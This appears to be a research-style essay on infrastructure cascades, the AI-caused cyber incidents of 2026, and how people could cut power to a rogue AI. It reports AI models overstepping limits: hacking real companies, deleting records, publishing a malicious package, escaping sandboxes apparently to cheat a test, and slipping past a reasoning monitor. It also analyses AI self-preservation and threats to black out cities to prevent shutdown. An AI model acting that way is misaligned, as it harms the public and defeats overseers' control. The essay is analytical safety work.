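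Late on 19 October, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it applied the plan, a faster copy installed a much newer one, which the slow copy then replaced with its old one. The fast copy then deleted outdated plans, as it normally does, including the one now in use. This left DynamoDB's main address in the region blank at 11:48 p.m., and the software could not repair it. The collision could not have happened with only one copy running, but any breakdown of that copy would have stopped the updates.

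Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes. At 1:15 a.m. a temporary fix restored some internal tools they needed for the rest of the work, and by 2:25 they had restored the addresses. The outage had therefore slowed its own repair, much as in Danziger and Barabási's model.

The outage continued after the addresses were restored, because other services had broken down in the meantime. AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual servers, which run on physical machines. Controllers check each machine every few minutes and renew its "lease", a temporary record of which controller manages it. These checks needed DynamoDB, so leases began to expire while it was down, and AWS could not start new virtual servers on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the controllers tried to renew all the expired leases, but there were so many that the attempts timed out and the retries joined the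 same queue.

AWS had no recovery procedure for this. After several failed attempts, engineers limited new requests at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the controllers, which emptied the queues. Every machine had a lease again by 5:28.

The backlog then delayed network settings for newly started virtual servers. Load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, tested the new servers and removed those that failed, then put them back when they passed the next test. This switching overloaded the testing system, which started taking healthy equipment out of service. Engineers stopped these removals at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic process.

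| Service | What it does | Why it failed | Fully working again |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Stores data | Its main address was blank | 2:40 a.m. |
| EC2 | Starts virtual servers | Its controllers needed DynamoDB, then had too many leases to renew | 1:50 p.m. |
| Network Load Balancer | Spreads traffic across servers | New servers lacked network settings | 2:09 p.m. |
| Lambda | Runs short programs on request | It needed DynamoDB, load balancers and new servers | 2:15 p.m. |
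| Connect | Runs call centres | It needed DynamoDB, load balancers and Lambda | 1:20 p.m. |
| Redshift | Analyses large sets of data | It needed DynamoDB, and some damaged clusters needed new servers | 4:05 a.m. the next day |

The original fault lasted about two and a half hours, and clearing up its consequences took nearly 12 more. The damage spread mostly in one direction, from DynamoDB to the services that depended on it, rather than back and forth between services as in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues.

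The effects reached well beyond Virginia. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours, along with Amazon's video and music streaming. People phoning companies that used Connect heard busy tones or silence. For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every region could not use one common type of login, because a defect sent their requests to Virginia. AWS moved its customer support site to another region as planned, but it still locked out legitimate users.

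Virtual servers that were already running stayed up, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. An AI on those servers could probably have kept running through the outage, but it could not have started more copies of itself in that region and might have lost access to data it needed.

### A faulty update on 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells software that watches companies' computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers at once, and those that installed it crashed. This was a common-mode failure, in which an airline's computers and a hospital's crashed because both ran the same software, without one crash causing the other.

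Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines (Fortune, 2024). But CrowdStrike's customers are mostly large organisations, so the failure disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines. Airlines cancelled 5,078 flights worldwide that day, 4.6% of the schedule, according to GlyphSignal's *2024 CrowdStrike related IT outages*, although an unrelated Microsoft outage made the disruption worse.

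Technicians had to repair each computer by hand because they could not do it over the Internet. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, a year's work for roughly 1,000 people. *CrowdStrike failure* reports that many companies were still restoring their systems days later. Most AI servers run Linux rather than Windows, so a similar fault could leave an AI running while people lost the computers they rely on.

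The most careful measurements of the harm come from hospitals. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues regularly checked from outside whether hospitals' internet services were responding. Of the 2,232 US hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had disruptions just after the CrowdStrike update. Outages of one type of connection to patient records rose from about 6 a day to 128.

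The researchers identified 1,098 affected services, of which 239 dealt directly with patients, including health records, scans and fetal monitoring. More than half of the 1,098 were either irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. About 58% of the hospital services whose recovery the researchers timed were back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The researchers did not measure injuries or deaths, and could not tell whether hospital staff had found a workaround.

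Hospitals have "downtime procedures" for working without their computers, often on paper. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reported that hospitals affected by the outage used these procedures, and that some delayed or cancelled treatment or diverted patients. Tully and colleagues warn that hospitals are often poorly prepared to use downtime procedures, which earlier research associates with more medical errors.

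### Seven days in November 2026

Seven large organisations had outages between 11 and 17 November 2026, and the timing led many people to suspect a connection. Most of the details in this table come from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
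| 11 November | Microsoft | Email, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot | A server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The network for air traffic control | Incompatible routers |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments, which were delayed | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departures, which were delayed | Not reported |
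| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Website and app logins | A "technical issue" |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal classified network | Maintenance |

The FAA's failure had the most visible effects. A nationwide ground stop kept planes from taking off for more than four hours. It was only the second since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, some of them cancelled for other reasons, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Richardson's *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (2026) puts the total at nearly 20,000.

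Early reports blamed a newly installed router. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that maintains the network, later found that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent switch from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. The routers overloaded the network with messages. L3Harris had tested its equipment for years without finding the problem.

The government and the companies involved said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by an attack. That does not rule out a link, but most of the outages have an ordinary explanation. In the same period, somebody attacked an unclassified CIA system, but the attack stole information rather than causing an outage.

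AI had an indirect role in at least one of the outages. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that after this patching some NSA systems did "not come back up" as expected. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report no link to AI for the other outages.

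Rushed patching is difficult to avoid. After its own failure, CrowdStrike said it would send future updates to customers in stages (Associated Press, *CrowdStrike blames ‘undetected error’ for outage that grounded thousands of flights*, 2024), so a faulty update should reach only a few computers before somebody notices. But Google reported in November 2026 that attackers were using AI to work out from patches which flaws they fix. A company that spends a week testing a patch may be giving attackers a week to use the flaw. By making it riskier to delay patches, AI can make outages more likely even if it isn't misaligned and doesn't operate any of the systems that fail.

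### Losing computing and losing AI

These outages show that people depend heavily on computing, but not that they depend on AI models. Signal needs servers and databases to deliver messages, but it could presumably still deliver them if every AI model stopped and those servers kept running. Among the accounts of the seven outages in November, only Microsoft's mentions the loss of an AI model. Copilot failed at the same time as email, so it is hard to tell how much its absence mattered.

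How much people lose by switching off AI therefore depends partly on whether they can stop it without stopping the rest of the data centre. Shutting down a whole AWS region would probably do more damage than the October 2025 outage, because it would also stop the virtual servers that kept running during that outage.

The outages also show why c, the share of infrastructure that stops working without AI, is hard to estimate. CrowdStrike's update disabled under 1% of Windows machines, but it led airlines to cancel about 5% of flights and disrupted 34% of the hospitals in the study. Most of those hospitals probably kept treating patients, so 34% would be much too high if c counted only hospitals that closed. Using the share of machines disabled would greatly underestimate c, because a few important machines can stop a whole service.

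There is much less evidence about AI models themselves. Kolt and colleagues describe the harm a faulty AI could do if it controlled a wastewater plant, but the plant is hypothetical. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) present case studies of AI in farming, oil and gas, and waste management. They interviewed two people for each case study and say the results do not show how common such uses are.

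What is known about how these services work suggests that most could still do without AI models in 2026:

- **Power grids:** In Texas, control-room staff ordered most of the cuts that saved the grid. In Spain, automatic equipment cut off customers in response to a simple measurement, the grid's frequency. Neither method needs an AI model.
- **Hospitals:** Most of the services that Tully and colleagues describe are records, scans, monitors and staff schedules. These need databases and networks, though some hospitals may also use AI to interpret the results.
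- **Transport:** Air traffic control stopped because routers failed. Some ports also shut briefly after CrowdStrike's update crashed their computers.
- **Water:** Pumps need electricity and some form of control. How many water companies let AI models make decisions about them, and how well their staff could take over, is unclear.

This is a rough judgement, and it could soon be out of date because companies can start using an AI model much faster than they can build a power plant.

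### Whether staff can still work by hand

People can manage without computers for longer than they had to during the outages of 2024 to 2026. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that when a successful cyberattack forces hospitals onto downtime procedures, they stay on them for more than 24 days on average, at an average cost of $10 million. Hospitals can evidently treat some patients for weeks without their usual systems, though probably less safely.

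In other services, working by hand is barely possible. The FAA stopped flights from taking off rather than direct the usual traffic without its network. This protected passengers from collisions, but they lost the service completely. A hospital can't suspend care in the same way, because emergencies such as heart attacks can't wait.

A manual plan can also depend on the system it is meant to replace. Akamai, a rival cloud provider, says that some AWS customers' written instructions for switching to a backup by hand assumed that AWS's control software would be available, and it wasn't. Akamai benefits from criticising AWS, but AWS's own account of its internal tools describes a similar problem.

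Losing AI could cause a problem that these outages did not. When a hospital loses its records system, its doctors still know medicine, so they can work on paper for a while. But if the hospital relied on AI to read scans and no longer employed enough radiologists, working on paper would not help. The hospital might be able to switch to another company's AI model, unless people were shutting down all AI or both models shared a fault.

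### How people could lose control without a rebellion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society even if no AI tried to take control. In their view, economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a dictator needs some cooperation. People can also vote, boycott and strike, but Kulveit and colleagues think being needed may matter more.

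If AI could do nearly all of this work more cheaply, people would lose the influence they have from doing it. Workers have received around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and that share could fall towards zero. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. A company that insisted on human supervision would fall behind its competitors. In the most extreme case, AI would outbid people for land and energy, and the economy would stop maintaining the infrastructure that people need to survive.

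Heninger expects an AI's need for human workers to restrain it. A serious problem with this argument is that companies might remove that need themselves, one job at a time, because each step saves them money. As they did so, people would have less power to stop an AI by refusing to work. People would also rely on AI for more of their services, so they would lose more by switching it off.

People could lose the necessary skills before AI was ready to take over their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over. For example, a water company that expected AI to run its plant within five years might stop training operators now. If the AI arrived late or turned out unsafe, the company would have too few people to run the plant.

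The argument depends on AI replacing people at nearly everything, and robots that repair power lines may be decades away. Repair crews could keep their influence until then. But crews also need people in control rooms who know which line has failed and which switches are safe to open. AI could take over that work without a robot body because it is done on screens. A country could therefore lose nearly everyone able to direct repairs while it still has plenty of line workers.

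In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another gradual danger, arguing that many smaller harms could weaken society over years until a fairly minor shock caused a collapse from which it could not recover. Most discussion of AI catastrophe concerns a single decisive event, such as a takeover. In the paper's scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, false information is everywhere, and hijacked household devices attack power grids and phone networks.

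Kasirzadeh cites Buldyrev and colleagues as evidence that local failures can overload other parts of a network. Their model supports the idea that a small further loss can bring down a weakened network. But it includes neither overloads nor repairs, and Kasirzadeh's argument depends on damage building up faster than people can repair it.

The outages of November 2026, several of them within a week, would be the start of such a process only if each left society a little less able to cope with the next. So far the responses mostly suggest the opposite. AWS turned off the faulty address software worldwide until it could correct it, CrowdStrike changed how it releases updates, and the FAA stopped installing new routers. These repairs do not refute Kasirzadeh's argument, which allows for partial recoveries. Better evidence for it would be outages that took longer and longer to fix, or hospitals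 that could no longer work on paper.

### What it costs to keep a fallback

One reply to both arguments is that people can choose to keep backups and the skills to work without AI. According to InfoQ, the AWS outage started a debate among engineers about using several regions or leaving the public cloud. Customers with data in other regions had already shown that a second copy can help. Kolt and colleagues write that AI systems with few connections to other systems probably pose less severe risks, so keeping an AI separate from a plant's controls may also limit damage.

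But people have to maintain backups too. At AWS, a conflict between backup copies started the outage, and a feature meant to remove broken equipment removed working equipment. A fallback may also fail when people need it, as when Portuguese power plants failed their first black start in 2025. Regular practice would help find such faults, but it takes staff away from other work, and Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition to discourage it.

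Governments could reduce that pressure by requiring every hospital and water company to keep a fallback, so that careful ones did not lose business to their rivals. The requirement would be fairly cheap for ordinary computing, because a hospital could print its forms and practise on paper one day a year. A fallback for AI that reads scans would cost far more, because the hospital would have to employ radiologists all year and give them enough scans to maintain their skills.

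## Could an AI start a cascade? The incidents of 2026 and a simulated attack

Most of the failures described so far began with bad weather, faulty equipment or human error. An AI could start one too, by mistake or on purpose. No AI appears to have caused a cascade in physical infrastructure yet, but in 2026 several developers admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Those incidents give some idea of how such a cascade might begin.

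### What AI models did in other organisations' computers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examines four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). All four happened during hacking tests that an outside company, Irregular, had built. In each test, Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional organisation's computers. The instructions said Claude had no Internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public models.

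- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted some records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a harmful software package in a public library that programmers use. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Claude then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
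- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty test setup, because Claude had repeatedly described the real Internet as a simulation. By September the company had decided that the models were also at fault, because they had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish the task.

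Researchers gathered part of the evidence for this by rerunning the models from various points in the incidents. When they added signs that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped by itself, but it kept attacking in most of its reruns.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies during Irregular's tests in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini stopped each time it identified the company as real. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said the intrusions caused no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment. Anthropic's reruns are a reason to be cautious about that conclusion, because a model that stops once may continue the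 next time.

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a configuration error by Irregular was to blame, and the model exploited a security flaw.

OpenAI's incident in July was more serious because nobody had left the connection open. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work alone and offline. They found flaws that let them reach the Internet, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to cheat on a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers.

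These accounts include no reports of disruption to electricity, water, transport or another physical service. The models took data and login details, and in one case deleted records. Many of their targets had weak security, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether the same models could have reached a power station's controls. In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned that a more capable model might compromise critical infrastructure.

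The intrusions were also easy to miss. The two companies that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had not noticed them. Anthropic found the first three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to search 141,006 test runs, and that search missed the January incident. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the surroundings were simulated.

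### What happened when people attacked Ukraine's grid

Human hackers have already cut off electricity on purpose. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) describes how attackers got into three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and, on 23 December 2015, opened switches at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. The attackers may have begun preparing 19 months earlier, in May 2014.

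A report by SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, and a US electricity industry body says the attack forced operators to switch to manual control. Crews went to the substations and closed the switches by hand. At one of the three companies, 30 substations were disconnected for three hours.

A second attack, in December 2016, hit one transmission substation near Kyiv and cut power to part of the city for about an hour. In the 2015 attack, people had operated the grid's controls remotely, but this time malicious software could send commands to the switches on its own. Staff again restored power by hand.

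Neither attack caused a cascade. In 2015 customers lost power because the attackers switched off the substations that served them, and the failure did not spread to the rest of the grid. The outage was far smaller than the one in Texas.

A deliberate attack could do more damage if the grid were already under stress. Spain's collapse began with the loss of 355 megawatts, while PJM coped with a load loss of about 3,800 megawatts in Virginia. An attacker who understood the grid could wait until it was under stress, but would still find it hard to predict how far the failure would spread.

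Ukraine recovered quickly because the lines and transformers still worked and people knew how to operate them by hand. The attackers had disabled the computer controls but damaged little of the other equipment. The outage could have lasted much longer if the grid had had no manual controls or if the attack had destroyed transformers.

An AI might need less time to prepare than the attackers in Ukraine did. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours. But this comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because breaking into a poorly protected website is much easier than learning how three electricity companies work.

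### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has studied how US officials might respond to a much worse attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants played senior national security officials advising the president.

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had only one.

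In the first half of the simulation, a huge cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the computers that control power and water systems. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, when the players learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, for reasons nobody understood.

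The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war, which might mean sending forces to the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so players in every run wanted a faster way to identify the attacker.

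They agreed more readily on steps that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The players also doubted that the government could shut down the affected systems. Their ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area. Such a weapon could also damage the grid, so people might cause a cascade while trying to stop the AI.

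The results show how 50 people responded, with no preparation, to a simulated attack. They give no evidence of how likely such an attack is, because RAND's researchers wrote it into the story and told the players that the agents had already spread worldwide.

But the finding about attribution fits what happened in 2026. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, despite having detailed records of what those agents had done. Gemini's intrusions happened in May, but Irregular says the developers only heard about the problems with its tests in late July. If a rogue AI were running on rented or stolen servers, developers might have no records to check.

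### Would an AI that needs the grid bring it down?

By Heninger's argument, an AI would not destroy the grid it runs on. How well this holds depends on the AI's goals, how far ahead it plans, and which grid it attacks.

An AI with long-term goals has the strongest reason to leave the grid alone. Let d be the chance that a blackout would permanently disable the AI, and r the chance that people would shut it down or retrain it if it did nothing. If a blackout would eliminate the risk of shutdown or retraining, the AI would survive with probability 1 − d if it caused one and 1 − r if it waited. Its dependence on the grid therefore restrains it only if d is greater than r.

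The failures in Texas and Iberia suggest that d might be close to zero if people could restore the power within a day or so. It would be close to 1 if the attack also killed the people who do the repairs and the AI could not replace them. Even if those people survived, the AI could not be sure of a quick repair, since the first attempts to restart the grids in Sicily and Portugal failed.

A blackout would also rarely end the threat that people pose to the AI. If people traced the blackout to the AI, they would have a much stronger reason to shut it down, which should discourage an attack even when d is small. This deterrent is weaker if the AI expects people to blame somebody else, as the players in RAND's exercise might have done.

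The models involved in the 2026 incidents do not seem to have had long-term goals. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had any goal beyond completing its assigned task. The longest run lasted about 34 hours, less than the 48 hours of diesel that data centres in Texas kept on site. An AI whose only goal is to complete its current task may lose very little if the grid fails tomorrow.

#### Accidents and mistaken beliefs

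An AI that depends on infrastructure can still damage it by accident, as OpenAI's agents showed on a small scale. The agents were using an internal software service to exchange messages and reach the Internet. On 4 July they overloaded it and it stopped working. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the service, which erased the agents' messages. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board on the rebuilt service.

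An AI might also attack a real grid because it thought the grid was simulated. Its need for electricity would not restrain it, because it would expect the real power to stay on. This mistake is plausible, since Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded that the real Internet was simulated. Anthropic later recreated parts of the incident in simulated tests. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. In another, the newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the results may not show what they would do on a real network.

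Even an AI that chose its target correctly might hit others by mistake. When Mythos 5 published its package, it did not know the security company existed. Software meant for one company's computers could similarly reach those of an electricity company.

#### An AI that does not care whether it survives

An AI that does not value its own survival has no reason to protect its power supply. It would still need some reason to attack the grid, and a person might provide one. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an AI can help cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what its user asks. Such an AI would not be misaligned in the sense of defying its user, and its dependence on the grid would not stop it.

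A user's own need for electricity might not deter them from telling an AI to attack a power grid, because the user, the AI and the grid could each be in a different country. Ukrainian media blamed the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid on hackers in another country, who presumably kept their own power.

#### A small blackout as a threat

A far-sighted AI could also attack a grid it does not need. A data centre in Virginia, for example, does not draw power from Ukraine or Texas. An AI could black out a distant city to show that it can, then threaten to do the same elsewhere unless people gave it more computing power or promised not to shut it down.

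An AI's dependence on the grid limits the size of the threat it can credibly make. People might not believe an AI that threatened to destroy every grid, because it would be threatening itself as well. A threat to black out one city for a day would be much easier to believe, particularly if the AI had already done it once.

To make a threat, the AI would also have to reveal that it was responsible. That would settle the question that divided RAND's players and could help governments cooperate against it. If crews could restore the power by hand within hours, as they did in Ukraine, people might put up with the blackouts while they looked for the AI. The threat would be more serious if the AI could keep cutting the power, or if people depended on it for something they could not replace in a few hours.

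#### An AI with its own power supply

An AI whose data centre had solar panels and batteries could black out the surrounding grid and keep running, so its need for electricity would barely restrain it. A gas-fired plant would protect it less, because power cuts can interrupt the gas supply, as they did in Texas.

An AI with long-term goals would still need technicians and chip factories. It could cause a blackout of several days without much risk to them, but a collapse lasting months might leave it with no one to replace a broken pump.

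### Why a blackout is not a permanent catastrophe

If an AI did cause a cascade, people would probably recover from it, as they have from every large blackout so far. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a disaster threatens humanity's future only if everyone dies, civilisation collapses and can never be rebuilt, or people permanently lose control of their future. The evidence that an AI could cause a severe disruption does not show that any of these would follow.

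They express this as an equation. Let C be a catastrophe caused by AI that affects all of civilisation, E any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q the chance of avoiding all three if C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C)(1 − Q) + P(E without C).

If P(C) were 10% and Q were 95%, the catastrophe would add half a percentage point to the chance of a permanent outcome. These numbers are only an example, and Sienicki and Sienicki estimate neither P(C) nor Q. The last term covers outcomes with no sudden disaster, such as the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

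Q can fall even when the world becomes safer. Suppose 20 out of 100 possible futures include a catastrophe, and two of those catastrophes are permanent, so Q is 90%. Better grid defences then prevent 17 catastrophes, including one of the permanent ones. Of the three that remain, one is permanent, so Q drops to 67% even though the risk of a permanent catastrophe has halved. A government that looked only at how often people recover from catastrophes could wrongly conclude that its defences had made things worse.

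A blackout would be permanent only if something kept people from ever repairing the grid. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so some would probably survive and adapt. A year without power would not by itself prove that people could never restore it.

The AI's dependence on the grid helps people recover from an attack even when it does not deter one. An AI that loses grid power cannot interfere with repairs once its generators run out of diesel, whereas an AI that stays online can attack the grid again each time people restore it.

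| Type of AI | Would dependence deter it from causing a blackout? | Could it obstruct the repairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Has long-term goals and needs the local grid | Yes, if the blackout might last longer than its diesel | Until its backup power ran out |
| Causes a blackout by accident | No | Probably not on purpose |
| Does not care about surviving | No | Until its backup power ran out |
| Threatens a distant city | Not from a small blackout, but from a worldwide one | Yes, because its own grid would still work |
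| Has its own power supply | Only from one long enough to stop maintenance | Yes, until its equipment failed or people shut it down |

The answers in the second column assume that the AI runs in one place. Copies on several grids could continue an attack after one grid lost power, and malicious software left on a grid's computers could cause trouble after every copy had stopped.

An AI that used threats might never need to cause a large cascade. People who feared losing their electricity could give in to it and lose control of their future while the grid kept running. That loss would be permanent only if they could not take control back later, for instance because they could no longer run the grid without the AI.

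## Shutting AI off by cutting its infrastructure

People could cut an AI's power before or during an attack. The options range from shutting off a single data centre to exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Broader measures reach more copies of the AI, but they also deprive people of more of the infrastructure they rely on.

### What Texas can disconnect

Texas's *S.B. No. 6* (Senate Bill 6), which became law in 2025, lets utilities cut off large electricity users in an emergency. It sets standards for new sites that would draw more than 75 megawatts, a threshold the state's Public Utility Commission can lower if necessary. Before such a site connects, the utility must have a way to cut its power during "firm load shed", when the grid is so short of electricity that some customers have to lose it. This rule covers sites connected after 31 December 2025, except critical gas facilities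 and some industrial plants.

The law is meant to keep the grid running and has nothing to do with AI safety. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the law could prevent a repeat of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power while nearby industrial sites kept theirs.

SB 6 also gives ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, a gentler option for large sites whose backup generators can cover at least half of their demand. ERCOT can have the utility order such a site to either start its generators or use less power. Both choices leave more electricity for homes, but an AI at a site that started its generators could keep running. ERCOT can use these powers only when electricity is short, so SB 6 would not help anyone stop an AI that escaped when electricity was plentiful.

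In July 2026 the commission applied the law to a 260-megawatt AI data centre beside a wind farm. According to Utility Dive, the site must be able to drop its whole load within 30 minutes, with a physical breaker if necessary. The developer and the planned operator had argued that taking the entire site offline was disproportionate. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, said such a site now "essentially requires full backup capacity", enough to run without the grid for a meaningful period, though he called this an untested assumption. If he is right, a rule that makes data centres easier to disconnect also gives their owners a reason to build generators that could keep a rogue AI running.

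In July 2026, Texas approved ride-through rules under which a large new site must leave the grid when told to, but may not disconnect whenever its own equipment reacts to a voltage dip. In August the governor ordered a pause on new data centre connections while the state audited ERCOT's queue of connection requests, which had reached 474 gigawatts. The commission adopted its general connection standards in September, after dropping a non-refundable fee and extending some deadlines, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026).

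The pause shows that a government can quickly deny new data centres grid power, but it did not turn off existing ones. Most of these rules also don't apply to sites that never connect to the grid. ERCOT now studies requests of 75 megawatts or more in batches, Utility Dive reports, but that process generally doesn't cover such sites.

### Why an order to cut the power could fail

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, that if US officials decided tomorrow that an AI had escaped, neither federal nor state officials could cut its power both quickly and lawfully.

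Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want the ability to cut grid power when a moderately dangerous AI is running on hardware that people can identify. A weaker AI presumably would not justify the disruption, and a stronger one might not stay on hardware that anyone could find. A developer that still controlled its servers could stop the model through software and leave the power on. If the developer refused, officials would realistically have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

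They identify five ways such an order could fail. For example, the AI may be hard to find, the law is unsettled, and backup power can keep data centres running, as it did in two recent events after they lost their grid connection.

Backup power may be the easiest of these problems to solve, if officials know where the site is. At full power, a 260-megawatt site would need roughly 50 tankers of diesel a day, and police could stop the tankers. If the site had its own gas plant, someone could close the pipeline. Solar panels and batteries have no fuel supply to cut, so people would have to go in and disconnect them. Staff inside the building could cut off backup power much faster than a court could, if they were willing.

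Electricity companies might help officials find the AI. Anyone connecting a very large data centre has to deal with the local grid company before the site opens. Regulators could use that process to ask what kinds of AI the site will run, who its customers are, how to turn off its generators, and which hospitals or banks would lose service if it shut down. Quebec's electricity company already has a separate rate for one kind of computing, cryptocurrency mining, and can make miners reduce their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice.

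The answers would go out of date, because a site can start running a new model without drawing any more power. Electricity readings can't be used to distinguish a rogue AI from weather forecasting software. Grid companies also have little expertise in AI, so another agency would have to check what the owners told them. The information would be most useful for shutting down an AI in a few large data centres, and much less useful for one spread across small sites or running abroad.

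### Bills that would create a kill switch

Some legislators want more direct powers. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which he and a Republican colleague introduced in July. The act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to remain technically able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Shutting down one model would spare the data centre's other customers. But it would work only if the company still controlled every copy, which is doubtful if the AI has already escaped.

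In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed powers over whole data centres as well as the AI systems in them. The text, published as ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would allow later regulations to give a minister these "last-resort powers" for use in an "AI security or operational emergency". Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the aim as dealing with an AI that poses a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

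Closing a whole data centre could cut off many services that have nothing to do with AI, as the cloud outages did. A British order would also not apply directly to servers in Virginia, even if British hospitals depended on them.

Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out the decision. But Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, thinks it is still unclear who should decide, what a kill switch would turn off, and when using it would be justified.

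### Using AI against AI

National powers would be much less useful once an AI had copies in many countries. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, that it threatens an imminent catastrophe for people and the US government, and that it might be able to survive without human maintainers. This is a harder case than the one Heninger describes. If the AI still needed technicians, people might only have to isolate it and wait for its equipment to fail.

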